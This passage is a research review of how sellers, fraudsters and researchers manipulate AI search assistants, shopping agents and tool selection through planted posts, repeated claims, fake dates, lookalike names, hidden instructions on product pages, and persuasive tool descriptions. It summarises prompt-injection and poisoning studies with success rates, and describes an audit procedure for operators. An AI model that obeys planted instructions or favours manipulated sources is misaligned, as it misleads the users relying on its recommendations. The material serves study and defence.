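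Companies can place text on forums much more easily than in earned media, the other kind of third-party source. To appear in earned media, a company has to interest a journalist or pay a publisher to host its text. Posting on a forum takes only an account and some time, so planted posts are an obvious tactic, although moderators may delete them.

### What a name is worth

The largest study of named sources on recent models is by Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*. Twelve models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers to meet 4,822 requests, and selected items from the results. The researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. From these comparisons they calculated a preference score for each site:

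score = (e^r − 1) ÷ (e^r + 1 + t × e^(r ÷ 2))

Here *r* is the site's rating, which is zero for the average site, and *t* reflects how often the model selects both items in a pair or neither. With invented values of 0.5 for *r* and 2 for *t*, the score is 0.12, so the model would select the site's items 12 percentage points more often than the average site's.

All twelve models favored Walmart, by 11 to 25 points. Ten favored Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which sells much the same thing. These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of the two. The typical model selected the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favored site and the better item came from an avoided site. The rate was 19% when both sites were neutral and 2% when the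 favored and avoided sites were swapped.

But the model might prefer Walmart's listings because they contain more useful details. To isolate the effect of the name, the researchers took two equally suitable items, one from a favored site and one from an avoided site, and showed them to the model with the correct sources and then with the sources swapped. They ran both versions in both orders, for four trials per pair. Each item carries each name once in each position, so any advantage from its text or position cancels out.

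The table shows, for some of the models, how many percentage points more often an item won under the favored name.

| Model | Products | Hotels | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

A difference of 27 points means that GPT-5.6 Luna picks the product with the favored name 63.5% of the time, assuming it always picks one of the two. Across all twelve models, 33 of the 36 differences were statistically significant. None of the twelve is a current flagship, but in the Qwen and Llama families the newer models had stronger preferences in the search test, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

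Hiding all source names and addresses in the original search results reduced the advantage of favored sites by an average of 5.8 points and the disadvantage of avoided sites by 5.9. Among the most common sites, the typical advantage was 15 points and the typical disadvantage was 18. These figures cover different sets of sites, but they suggest that much of the preference came from the rest of the listing rather than the source's name or address. In nine of the eleven models in this test, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the effect of showing the source.

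The shop's name affected the models' choices partly because the listings lacked information. When a listing had no price, models sometimes justified choosing it by reasoning that the shop was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings lowered the favored site's share in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the address was unrelated to the price made almost no difference.

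A seller can get a shop's name attached to its products by listing them there, usually for a commission. Many honest sellers already do this, so an operator can't treat it as manipulation. The operator would do better to fetch the missing prices.

An operator who runs a swap test also has to vary any labels that identify the options in the prompt. If the newspaper's review is always labeled "source A", the test may measure a preference for the letter rather than for the newspaper. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) describes tests in which models chose among meaningless codes such as ZK and MP. The models favored some codes over others in 743 of 1,053 test conditions, while Grok 3 took whichever option came first.

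### Newspapers, governments and strangers

Swapping outlets' names also changes which news articles a model selects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. Each model had to choose one of the three articles. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers put those outlets' names on right-leaning articles, the models tended to choose those articles instead. Telling the models not to favor any source did little and sometimes strengthened the preference. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini and others of similar age or older.

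Some of these preferences are reasonable, because a publisher's record is evidence about an article when the model can't check the article itself. In a separate test with research papers, a model chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The preference becomes a weakness when someone other than the publisher can use its name.

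Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit these preferences with lookalike names. Models usually ranked a publisher's web address or social media handle much as they ranked its full name if the two looked alike, but could fail to recognize the publisher if they didn't. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons by name but only 53% by its genuine handle, @apfactcheck. A model may therefore favor a fake handle that resembles a famous name over a genuine one that doesn't, and registering the fake costs little or nothing.

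Real publishers have reputations that are hard to separate from their type. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by inventing the sources. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or company that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and asked which value was right. They measured the effect of the sources by comparing the model's answers with and without names on the tables:

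source preference = probability of answer A with names − probability of answer A without names

Suppose a model gives the first table's answer a probability of 50% when neither table's source is named. If this rises to 62% when the first table is attributed to a government agency and the second to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 12 percentage points.

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models preferred even a table attributed to an unknown social media user to one with no source. They also favored newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

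In these tests, the source was only a line of text above a table. Someone writing a web page can type the name of a ministry just as easily. An operator can prevent this by labeling each text with the address it came from rather than the source the page names.

### Repetition beats rank

Repeating a claim was enough to reverse the order. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

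| Social media claim | Average shift | Source the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points | Government |

Adding a second witness had little effect if the text appeared only once, while a second copy of the text was almost as effective from the same user as from someone else. The models seem to have responded to the repetition rather than to the number of people who agreed. Telling the models to judge the sources' credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better in one small model.

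The test used exact copies, short contexts and a forced choice without step-by-step reasoning, so the effect may be smaller in a live assistant. But in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, models were also swayed by paraphrased copies, which would get past a filter for duplicates. An outsider can repeat a claim much more easily than get a government to endorse it. The main difficulty is getting the search to retrieve several of the copies.

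### Model-written text and recent dates

Some favored signals are properties of the text itself, regardless of who published it. Neural retrievers, which compare meanings, tend to rank text written by a language model above human-written text with the same meaning. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) summarizes several studies with this result and notes that keyword search shows no consistent preference. One explanation is that model-written text has lower *perplexity*, meaning that a language model can predict each next word more easily. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes the preference to the examples used to train retrievers.

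Language models may also prefer model-written text when they write the answer. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which models given conflicting texts favored the model-written one.

Anyone can have a model rewrite a page for almost no money, but the benefit is uncertain. In *SAGEO Arena*, such rewrites slightly reduced retrieval even when the search matched pages by meaning. An operator can't just demote model-written pages, because many honest publishers now use models to write.

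Models also favor passages with recent dates, even when the dates are false. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented publication dates to passages from two standard search collections and had seven models rerank them. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list. The upper half of the list became newer by about four months with the least affected model, Qwen2.5 72B, and by 12 to 15 months with the most affected, Llama 3 8B. In direct comparisons, a date alone could change which of two passages a model judged more relevant.

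A recent date can also make a model sound more certain. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence in their answers to science questions when the supporting evidence was recent or came from a reputable source, but the models' accuracy did not always improve along with their confidence.

Live assistants do cite newer pages than Google returns. The table shows the median age of the pages in *Navigating the Shift*.

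| | Electronics | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 148 days |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 162 days |
| Perplexity | 90 days | 217 days |
| Google | 130 days | 493 days |

The researchers could date only 44% of Google's pages about cars and 62% of its pages about electronics, so the figures for Google are less certain. ChatGPT also adds the current year to many of its search queries, so a preference for recent pages may come from the search rather than the model. Chen and Koudas found only a weak link between age and citations within a single website. Pages one standard deviation older had 5.1% fewer citations, and the result failed one of their five reliability tests.

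Faking a date costs nothing, but the operator can check its own crawl history, which shows when the text last changed.

### Brands the model already knows

A brand's name can affect a model's recommendations more than the publisher's name does. Chen and Koudas gave the small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini profiles of five products, each with an excerpt from a third party, and asked for the best three. They hid or showed the brand and publisher names separately. Repeating an identical prompt changed the top three somewhat, so they used that variation as the baseline. Showing the brand names changed the results 2.1 times as much as repetition did for ChatGPT's model and 3.3 times as much for Gemini's. Showing the publisher names changed them 1.3 and 1.6 times as much, respectively.

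A famous brand name did not always help. With ChatGPT's model, the cable company Spectrum fell by 33 percentage points when its name was visible, while Google Fiber gained 12. In another test, the researchers assigned the brand names at random and told the model they had done so. Even so, the same profile reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

The model's knowledge of a brand also affects what it searches for. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries 67% of the time when its model would have recommended that brand for the question without searching, and 11% of the time otherwise. Unknown brands depend much more on what the search finds. In a market of small software vendors, the odds that an answer named a vendor were 39.7 times as high when it cited a third-party page naming that vendor. For the large internet providers, they were 4.2 times as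 high.

*Navigating the Shift* describes a more direct test of whether evidence can override this knowledge, though the results are not clear-cut. The researchers swapped two brands' names throughout the evidence and had GPT-4o rank the brands again. Well-known brands moved by an average of 2.6 places and obscure ones by 4.6. Shuffling the evidence without swapping the names moved them by 2.3 and 4.2 places, so the swap added less than half a place in either case.

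A model can know a product without recommending it. *The Discovery Gap* (Sharma, 2026) tested 112 startups that had done well in 2025 on Product Hunt, a site where people vote on new products. Some questions named the startup, and others asked for new products in its category.

| | Named in the question | Open question | Startups that ever appeared in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o mini, without search | 99.4% | 3.32% | 6 of 112 |
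| Perplexity, with search | 94.3% | 8.29% | 31 of 112 |

The 99.4% figure is a poor measure of recognition. Sharma counted any answer containing the startup's name as a success, so a reply saying the model had no information about the startup would count if it repeated the name. Sharma also points out that a model's training data cannot cover products launched after it was trained. A sound test would check whether the model's description of each startup was correct and include invented startups for comparison.

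The 3.32% is easier to interpret, but an answer to an open question has room for only a few products, so even a model with information about all the startups would leave most of them out. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show how many recommendations the startups lost.

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) more carefully separates listing candidates from choosing among them. For each of 171 requests for advice about cars, researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model list plausible candidates, then checked the list for cars that a community of users had named. At least one was among the first 40 candidates 76.6% of the time, and in those cases the model chose such a car only 26.5% of the time. In a related test, reading the request raised the model's probability of naming 28 of 69 missing cars, but not enough for it to list them.

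Auditors should report results for named and open questions separately, because the mix of questions can change which system scores higher overall. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (Martinez, 2026) gives an invented example of two systems. The first succeeds on 90% of named questions and 30% of open ones, and the second on 60% and 50%. If a fifth of the questions are open, the first system scores higher overall, 78% to 58%. If four fifths are open, the second does, 52% to 42%.

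In Sharma's data, startups appeared more often in Perplexity's open answers when more websites linked to them (a correlation of 0.32) and when Reddit users mentioned them more (0.40, after Sharma removed 52 startups with ambiguous names such as "Cursor"). A score for GEO features on the startup's own site had no significant correlation with how often it appeared. Popular products attract links and discussion anyway, so buying either might not have the same effect.

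Being known to the model from its training is the hardest of these signals to acquire, because a company needs wide coverage before the next model is trained. A small camera maker could instead publish a comparison with a famous rival, hoping the page will match ChatGPT's search queries that name the rival. But in the ChatGPT replay, the odds of being cited were about a third as high for comparison pages as for other pages at the same rank.

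## Testing product recommendations and tool choice

A small camera maker can rewrite its own product listing, even though it can't change what a model learned about its famous rivals. When an assistant recommends only one camera, even a slight preference for the new wording can decide which company makes the sale. Developers of tools, or plugins, are in much the same position. Several tools may do the same job, such as booking a flight or fetching the news, and the model chooses between them mainly by reading the descriptions their developers wrote.

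### Invented cameras and news plugins

Nestaas and colleagues tested both product recommendations and tool choice in 2024. In their main camera test, the hidden instructions raised the invented camera's recommendation rate on Bing Copilot from 34.0% to 59.4%, about the same as the rate for real brands. In another test, two invented cameras competed only with each other. Copilot always recommended both when neither page contained an attack. When one page did, its camera was 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as the other. Since Copilot had already been recommending the attacker's camera every time, the attack worked by getting Copilot to leave out the rival.

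The instructions don't have to be on the seller's own page. The researchers placed instructions on one news page to promote a different, invented newspaper. This worked in at most 25% of trials on Copilot. But in 80% of the successes, the answer did not mention the page with the instructions, so an auditor who read only the cited pages would have missed them.

In the plugin test, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus chose between plugins that each fetched news from one outlet, such as the BBC, and a neutral plugin that combined news from several. A manipulated description made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely as its competitors to be chosen. Some plugins' selection rates rose from 0% to over 90%.

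The camera pages mostly relied on hidden instructions, although greeting Copilot by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. In the plugin attacks, ordinary praise failed, but extreme claims worked, such as accusing every rival developer of serious crimes. Nestaas and colleagues write that these claims needed no explicit instruction, but their printed example ends with an instruction about which plugin to use. The 7.2 figure is therefore weak evidence that exaggeration alone can affect which plugin a model chooses.

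The attack's success also depended on its wording. When a user asked for the best camera and the attack text used the same phrase, the answer included only the attacker's camera 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for other phrasings.

The camera questions named the researchers' website. A smaller test avoided this weakness. The researchers' laboratory had a GitHub page that already ranked near the top of search results for the laboratory's name, and they added a footnote claiming that the page was the only reliable source about their work. They asked four assistants about the laboratory without mentioning the page. The attack succeeded in all 28 trials that they report. All these products have since changed, and Microsoft added protections to Bing after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024.

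### When every seller attacks

Nestaas and colleagues describe the competition between attackers as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by attacking, no matter what the others do, but all are worse off if everyone attacks than if nobody does. To test this, the researchers asked for a recommendation among four products and varied how many of the products' pages contained an attack.

The table shows by how many percentage points a seller's recommendation rate changes when the seller joins the attackers. The researchers' chart doesn't label these figures, so this is the most plausible reading of them.

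| Sellers already attacking | Bing Copilot | Perplexity with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | +32 | +17 |
| 2 | +28 | −7 |
| 3 | −16 | −99 |

The claim by Nestaas and colleagues that an honest seller always has a reason to attack seems only partly true. The first attacker on Copilot doesn't raise its own recommendation rate, though it may still profit because its rivals lose theirs. The last honest seller does better by staying honest. With Claude 3 Opus, it apparently received almost every recommendation, and it lost them all when it attacked too, because the model often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

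The evidence of a collective loss is clearer. On both engines, sellers did worse when all four attacked than when none did, and tests with real cameras and books showed a similar decline. The attacks reduced the total number of recommendations, whereas competing ordinary rewrites only shift recommendations from one seller to another. As a result, users also got less help.

When there were several attacks, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or called none. GPT-4 Turbo still favored attackers over honest plugins, but it called each attacker less often as more were added.

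### Ten products in a fixed order

Two other projects from 2024 tried to move products or pages up a model's list. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju computed their text from the model's internal values, which outsiders cannot see in a commercial assistant. Pfrommer and colleagues used prompt injection in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*.

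In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, CORE, with Kumar and Lakkaraju's and Pfrommer's. They prepared the two older attacks on a small open model and tried them on four commercial ones. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method worked on all four but brought limited gains, and Pfrommer's gave inconsistent results. CORE later came first most often in the live-page test by Kong and colleagues.

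CORE needs only the rankings a model returns. Jin and colleagues searched Amazon for 200 products in each of 15 categories, saved the top ten results and chose the last item as the one to promote. One model drafts a passage, adds it to that item's listing and prompts the target model to rank all ten. The first model then revises the passage and repeats the test until the ranking is close enough to the goal. The passage reads like either a shopper reasoning about the options or a customer review.

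Without CORE, the models mostly kept Amazon's order, and the last item never reached the top five. With whichever kind of passage worked better on each model, the last item came first in 80.3% of trials and reached the top five in 91.4%, on average across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to the reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3 responded more to the review.

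The fixed list makes these rates hard to apply to a real shop. The product was always among the ten that the model read, and CORE got its feedback from the same ten listings, whereas a real seller's competitors change. Part of CORE's success also comes from false evidence rather than from a preference for style, because the review describes a purchase that nobody made, and it is reasonable for a model to give weight to customer reviews.

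### Shopping agents

A *shopping agent* compares products and puts one in the basket itself. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, in 500 arrangements for each of eight product types. From the choices they estimated a strength *b* for each feature. If a product starts with a chance *p* of being the agent's choice, adding the feature changes that chance as follows:

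new chance = p × e^b ÷ (1 − p + p × e^b)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge had a strength of 1.06, and e^1.06 is about 2.89. The badge would therefore raise a product's chance from 10% to 24.3% (0.289 ÷ 1.189). The table applies the formula to other features, always starting from 10%.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
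| Move from bottom row to top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The shop controls the badges and the layout, so a seller can influence them only indirectly, for example by paying for a better position. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain list of data instead of a screenshot. The preferred position can also change without warning. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference moved from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview of the model with the official release.

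Sellers do control their descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. The rewrite had no significant effect in 18 of the 24 combinations of product type and agent. In the other six, it raised the product's share of purchases by 9 to 24 percentage points. The researchers tried only one rewrite for each combination.

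Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared the product choices of AI agents and people. Their software altered shop pages before the agent saw them, adding a line such as an expert's endorsement or a best-seller claim below a product's name. Seventeen models chose between 50 pairs of products, and 30 people made choices from the same pairs. The added lines changed people's choices by 9.9 percentage points, and the order of the products changed them by 4. Effects on agents were as large as 90 points or more across order, ratings, prices and added lines. The comparison is approximate because the agents had to open and scroll through pages, while the people used a simpler interface.

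### Pricing a sales claim

Choice rates can hide large differences between claims. If two products are otherwise identical, almost any reason to prefer one may decide the model's choice, so a weak claim can work as often as a strong one. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this by raising the price of the product with the claim until the model chose it only half the time. They call the price premium at that point the claim's *price-equivalent*. For example, if a model chooses the product in 60% of trials when it costs 12% more and in 35% when it costs 18% more, a straight line between the two points crosses 50% at a premium of 14.4%.

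These are results for GPT-4o choosing between headphones:

| Sentence in one listing | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral fact | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Low stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best seller with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Share of buyers who keep the product, against the share who return it | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, the neutral fact did as well as the best-seller claim. In the last row, both listings gave the same information, one in positive terms and the other in negative terms. The positive version won less often than the low-stock warning at equal prices, but it could outweigh a much higher price.

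Relevance mattered too. An endorsement from audio experts was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine.

A large price-equivalent can also mean that price has little effect on a model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%, so its price-equivalents are a poor measure of a claim's strength. Buecheler and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test that varies only the price. Their study used six pairs of products in each of two categories, and most of the models it tested are well behind the current ones. Kong and colleagues' test, which included GPT-6, is better evidence that wording still sways assistants.

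### Descriptions that get a tool called

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool, one with an edited description. They ran each pair in both orders, which was essential because GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct uses of the original.

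| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Claims active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Claims to be the most effective | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Same claim, plus advice to call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Several edits together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Praise alone had a large effect, and adding an instruction made it larger. Ordinary praise had failed in the news-plugin test, perhaps because those plugins offered different sources, which gave the model another basis for choosing. Persuasion is also harder to distinguish from prompt injection in tool descriptions, since they are supposed to include instructions on when to use the tool.

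These ratios overstate how much business a toolmaker would gain. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used each copy in about 47% of cases, averaged over both orders. The edit in the fourth row raised use of the edited copy to 78.3% and cut use of the original to 10.5%. Use of the edited copy therefore grew by only about two thirds, and the ratio reached 7.5 mostly because use of the original fell.

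Real tools differ in more than one sentence. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, collected ten groups of five tools that could all answer the same requests. They rotated the order so that every tool appeared in every position, and measured how far the models' choices were from equal shares:

bias = ½ × the sum, over all tools, of the difference between a tool's share of calls and an equal share

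If one of five tools gets 60% of the calls and the others get 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.4, meaning that 40% of the calls would have to go to other tools to make the shares equal. The seven models had an average bias of 0.25 to 0.37 between tools and 0.17 to 0.50 between positions. Five of the models, from different companies, tended to favor the same tools, so one well-chosen description could win calls from several assistants. The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning.

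*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports that newer models still have such preferences. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools. In August and September 2026, the researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning off or set to minimum. They changed one part of a tool's entry at a time. Models often called a tool more when its description explained the inputs, and never significantly less. The tool's name mattered less.

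The largest effects came from the input fields, which tell the model what information a tool needs. When the address field in one of two email tools was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose that tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was named "receiver", they chose it in 35% to 51%. The models may have taken "recipient_id" to mean an account number. A test of tool descriptions should therefore keep the input fields identical.

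Differences in what the tools could do could override these preferences. When a request included someone to copy in, and only one tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when that tool also used the unpopular name for its address field, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials, so the name sometimes led them to pick a tool that could not do the whole job.

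### A test with equivalent options

An operator can combine these methods in one test of its own assistant, using the product's real instructions and reasoning settings.

1. Take 40 requests from the logs. For each, write five listings with the same price, rating and specifications, plain descriptions and invented names. To test tools, use five copies of one tool with neutral names.
2. Run the plain listings in five rotated orders, so that each appears once in every position. Each should win about 20% of the time. If one does much better, its name or description already gives it an advantage and needs changing.
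3. Add the sales claim to one listing. Repeat with each of the five listings in turn and in all five orders, which makes 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 answers. Do the same with a neutral sentence of equal length.
4. Record how often the assistant chooses the changed listing, each of the others, each position, and nothing at all. Base the margin of error on the 40 requests.
5. Repeat step 3 with one of the unchanged listings 10% cheaper. If the claim wins nearly every time at equal prices, try several price differences.
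6. Put the claim in all five listings and check whether the assistant still makes a recommendation.

The following results are invented:

| Sentence added to one listing | Changed listing | Each other listing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% |
| Neutral | 24% | 19% |
| Sales claim | 40% | 15% |

The claim's effect is 16 percentage points, the difference between 40% and 24%. A seller could truthfully advertise that the claim doubled the product's sales or that the product now sells 2.7 times as well as its rivals, so the operator should report the rates themselves.

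The fifth step measures the harm to buyers. Suppose the assistant chooses the cheaper camera in 80% of answers when another listing has the neutral sentence, and in 60% when that listing has the sales claim. The claim then steers the buyer away from the cheaper but otherwise identical camera in 20 of every 100 answers.

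## Finding manipulation in deployed assistants

An operator reading a live answer doesn't know whether anyone has tried to influence it, whereas a researcher running a controlled test knows which listing contains the sales claim. Much of the public evidence about live assistants therefore comes from people who planted the text themselves, or from sellers and forum moderators who describe what they do or see.

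### Demonstrations

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a single article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their results in an invented hot-dog-eating contest in South Dakota and put himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes a tip that manipulating an assistant could be this easy. According to Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

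The trick worked without a well-known publisher, since Germain's site had few visitors, but it relied on an odd question. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's record of search interest in the subject was a flat line.

Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, invented a maker of luxury paperweights called Xarumei and spread conflicting stories about it. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that Ahrefs put 56 questions to eight AI platforms, and almost all the platforms used made-up details from third-party pages, even though the brand's own FAQ denied those details. But the brand had no history, so the assistants had little reason to favor its site over the others. They might treat an established company's denial differently.

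This kind of trick can succeed even in a crowded market. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend a fake deodorant brand over real products. Such stunts show that an attack can work, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails, since failed stunts rarely make the news.

### Sellers, fraudsters and hoaxers

In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (June 2026), Koebler reported that moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, had complained that companies selling peptides (here, often gray-market drugs) and hormone therapy were secretly posting there to influence AI answers. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects, which also stops honest users from starting discussions about them. Moderators are well placed to notice spam,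 but they can only infer why a company posts it, and their complaint doesn't show that any assistant's answer changed.

Some agencies describe their methods openly. PPC Land (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation in which Evan Bailyn, head of the agency First Page Sage, explained how it promotes clients. The agency places a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients. These statements look like independent opinions to the model, although the agency arranged them all. If several company blogs call a hot tub the highest-rated for sciatica, that can be enough to make it ChatGPT's first answer.

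Bailyn sells this service, so Bailyn's claims of success need outside confirmation. An admission of failure is easier to believe. One client wanted ChatGPT to stop describing the client as based in China, but major news outlets had already reported that. "We can't fight against that," Bailyn said.

The best-documented commercial case comes from China. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, surveyed 13 firms that sell GEO or something close to it. Their table shows six of the eight Chinese firms, and none of the five English-market ones, advertising that they place content on several sites. (The text of the study puts the total at three.)

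The researchers then paid one Chinese seller $14 to promote an imaging technique they had invented. They gave it distinctive names and measurements and checked beforehand that no assistant or search engine produced them. Within 28 minutes of payment, the seller had published 13 posts on five sites. An hour later, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competing pages, so it doesn't show how often such services work.

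Criminals may exploit the same weakness. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women, and that manipulated Google AI Overviews helped convince the women that the man was a professional football player (Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*).

Others do it to sabotage AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding false information to AI companies' data collectors. Similar coordinated hoaxers once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

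### Planted topics on ten assistants

Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test that recorded failures as well as successes. In April 2026 they wrote articles on three topics: an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard, and the familiar question of whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each article contained *markers*, made-up names and figures that would identify the article as the source if an assistant repeated them.

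The researchers used ordinary accounts to publish an article on each topic on nine sites that assistants often cite, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese sites Zhihu and Sohu. For a week, they asked ten assistants five questions a day about each topic. The assistants were ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese products.

| Topic | Assistants that cited an article | Share of all answers citing one | Share after the first citation | Answers with a marker after the first citation |
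|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | about 39% | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | about 9% | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | about 5% | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns start on the day an assistant first cited an article, so they leave out the assistants that never did. The shares of all answers are estimates that assume each topic accounts for a third of the 1,004 answers.

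*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported that four English-language tools cited the concept and that the other topics mostly failed. That is a fair summary of this table, since the other four assistants that cited the concept were Chinese, but it leaves out a second round in which the planted pages did much better. The researchers invented ten more subjects, including a toy, a theme park and a soymilk shop, and published one article about each on three sites. Nine of the ten subjects were cited by at least one assistant, and a typical subject was cited by about half of the assistants. Planted pages appeared in 32.4% of 2,100 answers. The only subject no assistant cited was a storage box whose name they seem to have misread. DeepSeek did not cite a planted page in either round.

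The choice of site made a large difference. The researchers wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that assistants often cite. That article was always the first of the pair to appear in an answer. On the most successful of the rarely cited sites, no assistant used a post until there were 20. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations within a week. Germain needed only one article on a personal site, perhaps because search engines had already indexed the site and no other page answered the question.

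### Comments on pages that agents already read

An outsider can also add text to a page that assistants already use. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this on three open-source deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They asked the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and how to cancel a cable subscription. For each topic, they found the Reddit thread or other user-written page that an agent retrieved most often.

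The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words praising an invented product or service to the short extract from one page. They did not post anything online.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the added words | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invented product or service | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Same, counting only runs where the agent received the words | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

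According to the study's summary, 38% to 51% of reports cited the added text, but those figures come from the last row of the table. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invented product or service. When an agent received a whole Reddit thread with a longer passage added at the end, the passage worked about as well, even though it made up at most 4% of what the agent read.

Success also depended on the subject. When the systems received the words, Co-STORM named a fake roadside-assistance service in 67% of its reports and STORM named it in all of them. Co-STORM named a fake cryptocurrency investment in only 30% of its reports, and STORM never did.

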